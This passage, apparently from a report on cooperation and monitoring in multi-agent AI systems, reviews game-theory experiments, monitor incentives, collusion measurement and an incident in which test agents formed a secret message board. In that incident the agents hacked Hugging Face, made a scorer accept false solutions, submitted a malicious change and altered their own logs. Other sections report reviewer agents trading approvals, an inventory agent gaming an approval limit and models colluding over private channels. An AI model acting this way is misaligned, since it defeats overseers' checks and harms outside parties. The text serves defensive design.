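- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money and the other decides whether to share the returns.

Agents kept the same partners under repetition, while under reputation they met new partners every round and saw those partners' records. In both cases, the prompt stated an 80 per cent chance of another round, and agents saw the last three rounds. Under mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, the agents voted, and they then played with the option of accepting the winning proposal.

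The scores below run from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after simulated selection.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
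| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts lead mainly because of their results in the public goods game. They were level with mediation in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did better than either in the trust game. With only four games, the average for repetition has a standard error of 0.14, so repetition's rank below mediation is uncertain.

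In a stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues ran as an extra check, the ranking of the mechanisms was almost reversed. The average payoff, out of a possible 5, was 3.67 with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition and 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation. Agents in a stag hunt need only reassurance that the others will cooperate, and two of the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, handled contracts poorly. A designer should therefore identify the game the agents are playing before choosing a mechanism.

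To simulate selection by operators who switch to more successful models, the researchers started with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increased the shares of those that earned more. With no mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and the average fell further. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection removed the models that played badly, and cooperation became almost universal. The method does not work for reputation, because it needs a payoff for each fixed match-up of models and reputation involves changing partners. No model learned anything, and nobody added an agent built to exploit the others, so the simulation is weak evidence about a market in which developers try to beat the mechanism.

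Contracts can also leave some agents worse off, which the overall averages don't show. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned under full cooperation. Claude's figure varied widely between runs, but a designer who lets agents write contracts should still limit how much one agent can promise to pay another.

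### Why more history did not help reputation

The fuller record gave lower scores in all four games, even though in theory agents need it to tell punishment from cheating. It shows what a partner did, which agents it did this to, and how those agents had behaved.

One likely reason is that the agents had to interpret the record without an agreed norm, and Tewolde notes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that they had no way of agreeing on one. Suppose A defected on B, who had defected on C. A broke the norm if agents should always cooperate, but followed it if they should punish defectors. Tewolde also suggests that some mechanisms are easier for an agent to turn into a decision than others. A contract states the new payoffs, but a reputation record leaves the agent to infer what its partner will do, and extra detail may only add clutter.

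The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. Under the reputation mechanism, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players in their written reasoning for 58 per cent of decisions, far more than under any other mechanism. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. An agent has no reason to build a good record if that record does not earn cooperation.

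The evidence against longer records is weaker than it appears from the main scores. Tewolde and colleagues also tried five combinations of settings in the prisoner's dilemma, and the fuller record did better than the simpler one in two of them. Showing three past rounds worked less well than showing two, and slightly less well than showing four.

Much longer histories do reduce cooperation, at least in some models. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds with the same partners. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when shown two past rounds and 21 per cent when shown 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more.

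When the researchers kept the prompt equally long but replaced the real history with invented cooperation, the agents cooperated much more. The record of old defections therefore reduced cooperation more than length alone did. Liu and colleagues suggest that a long record keeps old retaliation visible to the agents, which prolongs the conflict. A monitor can keep the full log and show the agents a short summary, with a label on any defection that was a justified punishment.

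Reputation may also work better when agents can choose their partners. In 2026 Siyue Ren and others described RepuNet, a system in which language-model agents form opinions of each other from direct dealings and gossip, and can cut ties. RepuNet kept cooperation from collapsing in three scenarios, and its agents isolated exploitative members. *CoopEval* assigned partners at random, so an agent never lost partners because of a bad record.

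The ranking also depends on how the researchers implemented each mechanism. Tewolde stresses that they tested only one or two versions of each. Voting probably helped mediation and contracts because the whole group could use one good proposal, including models that could not have written it. A fairer test of reputation would let agents vote on a norm for judging each other.

The contracts also had advantages that a real system may lack. The software detected every action without error and made the payments automatically, all at no charge. But someone has to pay to verify an action such as reading code carefully.

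### Who pays for enforcement

Punishing a defector benefits everyone who works with it, but the punisher may bear the whole burden. An agent that benefits from enforcement but leaves the burden to others is a second-order free-rider, even if it contributes fully in every other way.

In the seven-agent public goods game, an agent gains 15.43 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20. Suppose the other agents can remove three of its tokens for each one they spend. They must then spend six tokens in total to deter it, which removes 18. If this makes it contribute fully in the next round, each of the other six agents gains 4.57 tokens.

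An agent that pays all six tokens therefore loses 1.43 if the improvement lasts one round, and comes out ahead only if it lasts longer. The other five gain immediately without paying. If the six shared the cost, each would pay 1 and gain 4.57, but an agent that doubts the others will pay has a reason to keep its token, because five tokens are not enough. Sharing the cost of enforcement is thus a coordination problem as well as a free-rider problem.

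### Experiments with people

People are more willing to pay to punish than this calculation suggests. In 2000 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had groups of four play a public goods game with and without the option of paying to reduce another member's earnings. Contributions fell over the rounds without this option and were much higher with it, even when the groups changed every round. In a 2002 follow-up, many participants punished free-riders even though no two participants met more than once, so punishers could not benefit if the people they punished later contributed more.

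Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let people choose in every round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that did not. Most initially preferred the group without sanctions, but by the end about 93 per cent had chosen the group with them. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adapts this research to language models and adds managers, elections and control over how visible punishments are.

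Punishment can also fall on cooperators. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the game in 16 cities. In some, participants punished people who had matched or exceeded their own contribution about as heavily as they punished free-riders. Revenge for earlier punishment is one possible motive. Where punishment of contributors was common, the option to punish did little to increase cooperation.

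A designer who lets agents punish each other can block much of this in software by rejecting any punishment of an agent that contributed more than the punisher. The rule again requires a reliable measure of contribution.

### Language models that can reward and punish

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their public goods experiment on the one by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents first chose between a group with sanctions and one without, and then made their contributions. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 more tokens, which they could spend on rewards of 1 token each and punishments of 3 tokens each. The prompts did not specify a goal for the agents.

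| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | near 0 at the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
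| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

People punished more than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite. Rewards are safer when monitoring is poor, because a mistaken reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while each token spent on punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. But someone has to keep paying tokens as rewards for as long as the agents cooperate, while a threat of punishment that deters defection uses none.

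Agents can lose more from punishment than they gain from cooperation. In a single run, o3-mini at its high reasoning setting contributed 12.6 tokens on average. With those contributions but no punishment, each agent would have earned about 47.5 per round. They earned 37, less than the 40 they would have had if everyone had contributed nothing and left the others alone.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not improve cooperation and may impair it. Their models date mostly from 2024, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and probably differed from the others in many other respects. Two of the five versions also ran only once.

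*CoopEval* provides a cleaner test because it ran Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. With no mechanism in place, both versions nearly always defected, as did the other recent models. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on written reasoning, including those that answer without it. Reasoning also made little difference under mediation, where the two versions scored 0.87 and 0.85.

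The setting seems to matter at least as much. GPT-4o never free-rode in the 15-round game, but it did so about 80 per cent of the time in *CoopEval*'s single-round public goods game, where it was instructed to maximise its own points. Choosing a non-reasoning model is therefore not a reliable way to get cooperative agents.

Other experiments give little reason to rely on agents to enforce cooperation themselves. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option of costly punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size. Punished agents hardly retaliated in the next round, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. A program converted the agents' written decisions into numbers, so some punishments may have come from misread text.

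Agents also seem reluctant to propose this kind of enforcement. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed what rules to adopt in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties, but always for an overseer or the software to impose. No group proposed that its members pay to punish each other, although an automated search for good rules produced one such rule. Leaving enforcement to the software may make sense when the software can do it, but someone still has to pay for the checks that enforcement relies on.

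One solution is to collect the money in advance. In 2010 Karl Sigmund and others used a mathematical model to compare individuals who paid to punish defectors after the event with individuals who paid into an enforcement fund beforehand. A fund makes second-order free-riders visible even when nobody defects, because they have not paid. The fund did better than individual punishment if it also punished non-payers, and worse if it did not.

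For AI agents, the designer can make paying for enforcement a condition of taking part. In the solver's game, with a minimum checking rate of about 24 per cent and a review cost of 1, the charge is about 0.24 per answer. Charging every principal this amount prevents any of them from leaving the cost to others.

### Rules that agents make for themselves

Agents may more readily accept rules they write themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* tests this in its five-agent fishery. An agent can propose a law as a short Python program. The software runs it on a copy of the fishery and reports the effects, and the agents then vote. If a majority approves the law, the software enforces it in every later round, so no agent has to spend its own resources to punish another.

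Eight models each played five times with laws they made themselves and five times without. When there were enough fish for everyone, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without any member starving was 52.5 per cent without laws and 75.0 per cent with them. This is promising but tentative, because the difference is not statistically significant after correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.21). When fish were scarce, the laws made no clear difference.

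The agents were much more willing to limit everyone's catch than to remove one member. Across 2,171 proposals, catch limits passed 35 per cent of the time, while laws whose preview named a member for removal passed 1.6 per cent of the time. Self-interest explains part of this. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85 per cent of the time when the preview named another agent for removal, and 3 per cent when it named Qwen itself.

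Timing also mattered. In a controlled test, agents voted on two versions of one law. Support was 8 per cent when the law removed a named member immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later round and the preview named nobody. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had not overlooked it.

These removals were meant to save food, and the agents removed had not necessarily broken any rule, so votes on a proven cheater might go differently. Still, a group that wants to use exclusion as a sanction would probably do better to adopt a general rule before anyone has broken it than to vote on each case. Procedure also affected the agents' votes, with support for removing another member falling by 28 percentage points when a note said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law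 provided.

Two changes helped in the harshest setting, where fishing alone could not feed all five agents. One was letting the agents reason at length, which raised the share of groups that lasted without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, mainly because the agents proposed and passed more laws removing members. This is another reason to doubt that reasoning always harms cooperation.

Starting with a treasury of 100 units of resources brought the same improvement more gently, and 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The agents still had to pass laws to distribute the resources. A reserve like this may be an easier way for a designer to deal with scarcity than better enforcement, since agents that can meet their needs have less reason to take more than their share.

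## Choosing who monitors and checking for coalitions

A fund can pay for enforcement, but someone or something still has to monitor the agents. The usual candidates are their peers, a supervising agent, a fixed program and a person.

| Monitor | Information | Cost | Independence | Incentive to check well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | Detailed, but only about agents they work with | Time away from their own tasks | Low, since they may trade favours or be copies | Weak, because the benefit goes to everyone |
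| Supervising agent | Can read any log and ask questions | Computing time for every log it reads | Depends on its model and on who runs it | Needs a reward of its own |
| Fixed program | Only what its rules cover | Very little once someone has written it | High, though agents can learn its rules | Needs none |
| Person | Knows best what the principal wants, but can read little | Highest per check | High, since people make different mistakes from models | Pay and reputation, though attention lapses |

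A fixed program is the best choice for checking anything a rule can fully describe, such as whether a reviewer opened a file before approving it. It can't determine whether the reviewer thought about the file's contents. Agents can also satisfy a rule without serving its purpose, as the retailer's inventory agent did when it kept each order just below the approval limit.

People are too slow to check everything. If a person needed five minutes to review each action, reading all 10,000 would take 833 hours, and reading only the 670 that the monitor flagged would take 56 hours. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent would reduce the number of flags to 278 and the reading time to 23 hours.

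A sensible arrangement is to have a program keep the records and draw the sample, a supervising agent read the sampled work, and a person decide on serious sanctions. The person should also recheck some of the supervising agent's verdicts, including some where it found nothing wrong.

### Who monitors the monitor

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked who monitors the monitor in a firm in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). When two people lift cargo into a truck together, the loaded truck does not show how hard each of them lifted, so each has a reason to slack. A specialist can watch them, but the specialist can slack too. Alchian and Demsetz's answer was to pay the workers agreed amounts and let the monitor keep whatever is left over.

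Suppose a team produces 10 units if the monitor watches and 7 if it does not. The workers receive 6 in total, and watching takes effort worth 1. A monitor on a fixed wage saves 1 by not watching. A monitor that keeps the remainder gets 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 by watching and 7 − 6 = 1 by not watching, so it watches.

The company that runs a team of AI agents usually keeps the remainder, so it has a reason to check its supervising agent. Training can give the supervising agent a similar incentive by rewarding it for the team's results minus the resources used. This works only if the supervising agent cannot influence how results are measured. If its reward depends on a quality report that it writes, it gains by overlooking faults. A monitor that keeps the remainder also gains by accusing honest workers if an accusation lets it withhold their pay. This is a serious problem when the workers serve other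 companies.

Another approach is to recheck a sample of the monitor's work. Suppose a monitor has to review 2,400 answers, each review takes 1 unit of effort, and a person repeats 2 per cent of the reviews, or 48. If a repeat always reveals a skipped review, the penalty when caught has to exceed 1/0.02 = 50 units to deter skipping. Repeating 240 reviews would lower this to 10. Without rechecks, a monitor that seldom finds anything has less and less reason to look, as in the inspection game.

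### A supervising agent with its own bonus

*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) works out how a designer should pay a supervising agent and how many workers it should oversee. In the model, the designer runs n identical workers. Each worker chooses an effort e, which costs it ce²/2 and produces output worth qe to the designer. The designer sees only a noisy measure of the team's total effort.

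The noise has variance G(n)σ², where σ² is the basic noise level and G(n) grows faster than team size because larger teams are harder to assess. Each worker receives a fixed payment plus a bonus of b for every unit of the measure, so it chooses an effort of b/c.

The workers also dislike variation in their pay, to a degree r. Ray's justification is that very low pay could exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down. A larger bonus exposes the workers to more of the noise, and the designer has to compensate them for this. If a fixed program does the measuring, the best bonus is

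b = q/(1 + rcG(n)σ²).

A supervising agent can use effort to make the measure more precise. If it spends effort m, at a cost of k per unit, the variance falls to G(n)σ²/m. The designer cannot observe m, and a supervisor on fixed pay would choose none, so the designer gives it a bonus β on the same team measure. Monitoring does not raise the supervisor's average pay, but it makes that pay less variable. The supervisor therefore chooses

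m = βσ√(rG(n)/2k).

The workers' pay also becomes less variable, so the designer can compensate them less. With this saving included, the best bonus for the supervisor is β = b√(n/2), which is larger than a worker's bonus in any team of more than two.

If the measure becomes noisier and the team size is fixed, the designer has to reduce the workers' bonus. If the designer can shrink the team, doing so removes some of the extra noise, and the bonus can stay higher. When G(n) is a power of n, these two effects cancel exactly. For G(n) = n², a worker's best bonus is q/2, however noisy the measure is and whether a program or a supervisor does the monitoring. The table shows the results for q = c = r = 1 and k = 0.195.

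| Noise σ² | Monitor | Best team size | Worker's bonus | Supervisor's bonus | Designer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Program | 10 | 0.5 | – | 2.50 |
| 0.01 | Supervisor | 32 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| 0.04 | Program | 5 | 0.5 | – | 1.25 |
| 0.04 | Supervisor | 8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

At the higher noise level, the supervisor still makes a larger team possible, but motivating it takes more than the larger team earns. With G(n) = n², a supervisor is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the best team size.

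A worker's bonus is exactly constant only when G(n) is a power of n, although Ray's abstract presents constant incentives as a general result. For other forms of G(n), the worker's bonus changes, but by less than it would in a team of fixed size. The supervisor's bonus changes in every case, as in the table.

The model depends on strong assumptions. The supervisor monitors only because it dislikes variable pay, so if it were indifferent to risk it would not monitor. A language model has no such dislike unless its training or instructions create one. The supervisor also can't lie about what it finds, because its effort improves the measure automatically. Ray assumes that workers are identical and output is the sum of their efforts, and does not test the model on real agents. The most useful lesson for a designer is probably that when work becomes harder to measure, making the team smaller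 may be better than changing the rewards.

Ray also finds that assigning the best supervisors to the best workers maximises output, because precise measurement is more valuable when workers find effort easier. A designer mainly worried about harm might instead assign the best supervisors to the agents that could do the most damage.

### Which peers observe which

When agents monitor each other, cooperation depends on how quickly news of a defection spreads. In *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, Wolitzky (2012) studied groups in which each member sees some members' actions perfectly and others' not at all. Under grim trigger, agents that see a defection stop cooperating, then the agents observing them also stop, and so on through the group. If everyone is equally well observed, the most cooperation the group can reliably sustain depends on how many agents learn of a defection and how soon,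 with later rounds counting for less.

Suppose seven agents each gain 1 unit per round from every other agent that cooperates, and the discount factor is 0.8. A defector saves its own effort every round but loses its partners one after another. The table shows how much effort per round an agent would be willing to spend on cooperating.

| Observers of each agent | Observations per round | Rounds until all the others stop | Most effort an agent will spend |
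|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour in a ring | 7 | 6 | 2.95 |
| Both neighbours in a ring | 14 | 3 | 3.90 |
| Everyone | 42 | 1 | 4.80 |

Going from one observer per agent to two raises the limit by 0.95 and takes 7 more observations per round, while going from two to six raises it by slightly less and takes 28 more. It would take fewer observations to have one observer per agent and make it post its findings where everyone can read them. If the posts are truthful, seven observations per round then achieve as much as 42.

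Wolitzky proves that adding a link to a fixed observation network lets every member sustain more cooperation, and that more central members cooperate more. A coordinator that everyone observes may therefore need less outside checking than an agent whose work only one other agent sees. Less uncertainty about monitoring also increases cooperation. For example, a designer could guarantee two reviewers for every change, rather than four for some and none for others, and still choose the reviewers at random.

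These results assume that observers never make mistakes. If observers can make mistakes, a false alarm would spread through the group just as a real defection does. Peers also have an incentive to leave the checking to each other, a form of second-order free-riding. A designer should therefore assign the checks and have agents respond to a published finding about a named agent rather than to each other's withdrawal.

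### Monitors that take the agents' side

A monitor may see a defection and keep quiet. Jean Tirole analysed this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), in which a supervisor sometimes finds evidence about an agent and can hide it but not forge it. If the evidence would cost the agent 10 units, the agent can offer up to 10 for the supervisor's silence. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor more than 10 for the evidence, or by reducing what the agent stands to lose.

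Doubling the penalty lets a designer check half as often, but it also doubles what an agent would give up to avoid a report. The supervisor's reward for reporting can be smaller if bribes are inefficient. For example, if the penalty is 10 and only half of what the agent gives up reaches the supervisor, a reward just above 5 is enough to prevent a bribe.

Two language-model reviewers can collude without money by trading approvals of each other's work. Frequently changing the pairs can make this exchange harder to sustain, because an agent that does a favour may never get one back.

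A monitor can also fail without colluding, because a language model often makes the same mistakes as the agents it watches. In 2025 Shashwat Goel and others found that language model judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. More capable models also made more similar mistakes, so a more capable monitor may not be more independent.

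In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Most of the records were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. This took six days and about $400,000 of computing credits.

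The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, but the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents in the attack had approved the change.

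GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the records, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found no specific case of an analysis agent lying, but was not confident that it would have detected one. The investigators thought that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that people could not have covered so much material in the time available. A designer in the same position can have people read a random sample of the original records instead of relying only on the passages the monitor selects.

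### Why checks on single agents miss coalitions

A coalition is a subset of agents that work together toward an aim other than the group's objective. Each member's behaviour can look normal when a monitor examines that member alone.

Suppose agent A reviews 100 changes. It approves all 20 of B's changes and 56 of the other 80, so its overall approval rate is 76 per cent. B also reviews 100 changes with the same results, approving all 20 of A's. If the average for all reviewers is also 76 per cent, neither agent's overall rate stands out. But a reviewer that approved each change independently with probability 0.76 would approve 20 in a row only 0.4 per cent of the time, and two such reviewers acting independently would both do so about twice in 100,000 cases.

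The monitor can notice this only if it records who approved whose work. The pattern doesn't prove collusion, because A and B may both write unusually good code. An independent review of a sample of their changes would help settle the question.

The number of possible coalitions also grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. If all ten are honest and a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest pairs, testing every pair produces about two false alarms on average. A monitor that searches for coalitions therefore needs stronger evidence than one that tests a single pair it already suspects.

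### Measuring collusion in actions and messages

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looks for collusion in what agents do and what they write. It uses tasks in which software can calculate the value of every combination of choices, and therefore the best result the group could have achieved. Regret is the difference between that result and the actual one.

For example, suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, each choose one of four tickets (requests for work on a program). Two tickets are worth 6 points and two are worth 4. Agents that choose the same ticket split its points, so the best total is 20, with one ticket each. C and D learn about the tickets from A and B. A and B agree to take the two 6-point tickets and tell the others about only one of the remaining two. C and D both choose it and get 2 points each. The total is 16, which is 4 below the best, so the group's regret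 is 4.

An agent's regret is how many more points it could have earned by changing only its own choice. A and B have a regret of 0. C and D could each have earned 4 points instead of 2 by taking the hidden ticket, so each has a regret of 2. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. In this example, it is 2 − 0 = 2.

| What happens | A and B's private messages | Total points | Coalition advantage |
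|---|---|---|---|
| A and B list every ticket | Ordinary | 20 | 0 |
| A and B agree to hide a ticket and do so | Suspicious | 16 | 2 |
| A and B hide a ticket without discussing it | Ordinary | 16 | 2 |
| A and B agree to hide a ticket but then list them all | Suspicious | 20 | 0 |
| A and B list every ticket, but C and D overlook one | Ordinary | 16 | 2 |

A monitor that reads only messages would miss a ticket that A and B hid without discussing it, and one that looks only at actions would miss a plan they made but did not carry out. The action-only monitor also couldn't tell whether A and B hid a ticket or C and D overlooked it. Repeating the task helps distinguish the two, because honest oversights should hurt A and B about as often as they hurt C and D.

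Some collusion would not show up as regret. If A and B privately reserve the two best tickets but tell the others about both of the remaining ones, the total is still 20. C and D cannot do better by switching, since sharing a 6-point ticket would give them 3 points instead of 4. Every agent's regret is 0, yet A and B have 12 points between them while C and D have 8. When agents work for different principals, a monitor should also compare the agents' average points over many rounds.

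### What happened in nineteen models

Nakamura and colleagues tested nineteen language models on assigning software tickets, moving patients and supplies between hospitals, and scheduling meetings. The agents exchanged messages before acting. In the main experiment, two agents had a private channel as well as the public one, and the researchers compared the results with runs in which everyone used only the public channel. GPT-5.4 scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

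| Change from runs without a private channel | Cooperative instructions only | Also told to maximise the pair's joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Message score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

According to the abstract, most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel, even when not prompted to. The count of 11 models out of 19 is weak evidence for this. If the channel made no difference and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about 32 per cent of the time. Telling agents to favour their pair has a much clearer effect, because the advantage rose in 15 models, and 15 or more would rise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

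The private channel also gave the two agents more opportunity to communicate, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of the extra communication from the effect of secrecy. In their example of a message from agents with ordinary instructions, one agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that its partner choose another to avoid duplicating work. A good teammate might send the same message, though it would be better to send it in a channel everyone could read.

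Models with higher message scores did not tend to have a larger coalition advantage. The correlation was −0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 with instructions to favour the pair, both weak for nineteen models. Part of the reason is that agents plan in their messages to collude but often choose actions that do not carry out the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". The agents may coordinate badly, have no action that would achieve their aim, or be stopped by a safeguard. The plan is still a useful warning, because the same agents might succeed if they had more control over the task.

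In the hospital experiments, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of department agents often failed. When a coalition with the supply agent tried to benefit itself, the whole system's regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as without a coalition, so a monitor that tracked only overall performance would not have detected it. Agents that control something the others need therefore deserve closer checking.

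Several agents can also mislead the rest by repeating a false claim. In the scheduling task, belief in a false claim about one colleague rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents spreading it, though the schedule was often less affected. A monitor should not count matching reports as independent evidence when the agents could have agreed on them beforehand. In the experiments, auditing the private channel and independently checking claims each reduced collusion significantly.

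In all these experiments, the researchers knew which agents might be colluding and could calculate the best possible result. A monitor of a long software project usually has neither advantage. It can instead compare the project with similar ones in which the suspected agents could not communicate privately, but this comparison will be much noisier.

### The message board of July 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had formed a far larger group than any in these experiments. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack.

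Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents worked together to find a general way to make the automatic scorer accept false solutions, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Leaving out the impossible tasks would have removed much of their reason to cooperate against the test.

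The agents also divided up the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but would give the group useful information. This is a problem for any scheme that deters each agent by threatening its own score, because an agent that expects to fail anyway has little to lose, and one that values the group's success may accept a lower score.

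METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the lessons for monitoring are inferences. One is that a monitor has to connect the records of different agents. The investigators reconstructed the events by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. A single record might show an agent doing a small job for another agent without showing what the job was for.

Another warning sign was that supposedly independent agents began doing the same thing. On 11 July, after one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose within hours from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. A monitor could watch for this without understanding the messages, by counting how many agents contact the same outside system. A sudden rise justifies pausing the agents until someone has investigated, although it can have an innocent cause,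 such as many tasks requiring the same website.

Some agents also altered small parts of the records of their own actions, so a monitor needs at least one record that the agents cannot change.

OpenAI had an early warning on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents in an earlier ExploitGym run that were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, after which OpenAI closed some of the routes they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. But OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet know about the board or see why communication between the agents mattered. A new board appeared on 8 July. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity from it until 19 July.

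The alert in June therefore identified the right behaviour, but nobody had decided in advance how to respond. For agents that are meant to be isolated, a designer could set a rule that any sign of communication between them stops the run until a person approves a restart. The designer can also test the isolation beforehand by giving one agent a harmless, unique phrase and checking whether the phrase turns up in any other agent's records.

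When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, had risen sharply. Counting unauthorised messages would have missed this change. OpenAI thinks the behaviour grew out of training that rewarded agents for working together through an official tool. Designers who train agents to cooperate should therefore also test whether the agents stay within the channels they are permitted to use.

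Checks on single agents might still have stopped much of the damage. OpenAI's products use an automatic reviewer, a model that examines risky actions before they happen, but the company had not applied it to these agents. When OpenAI later tested the reviewer on a set of records from the incident, preliminary results showed that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. By then, the company knew what kind of behaviour to look for. Even so, a coalition has to act through its members, and a check that blocks a harmful action works whether or not the monitor knows that the agent had help.
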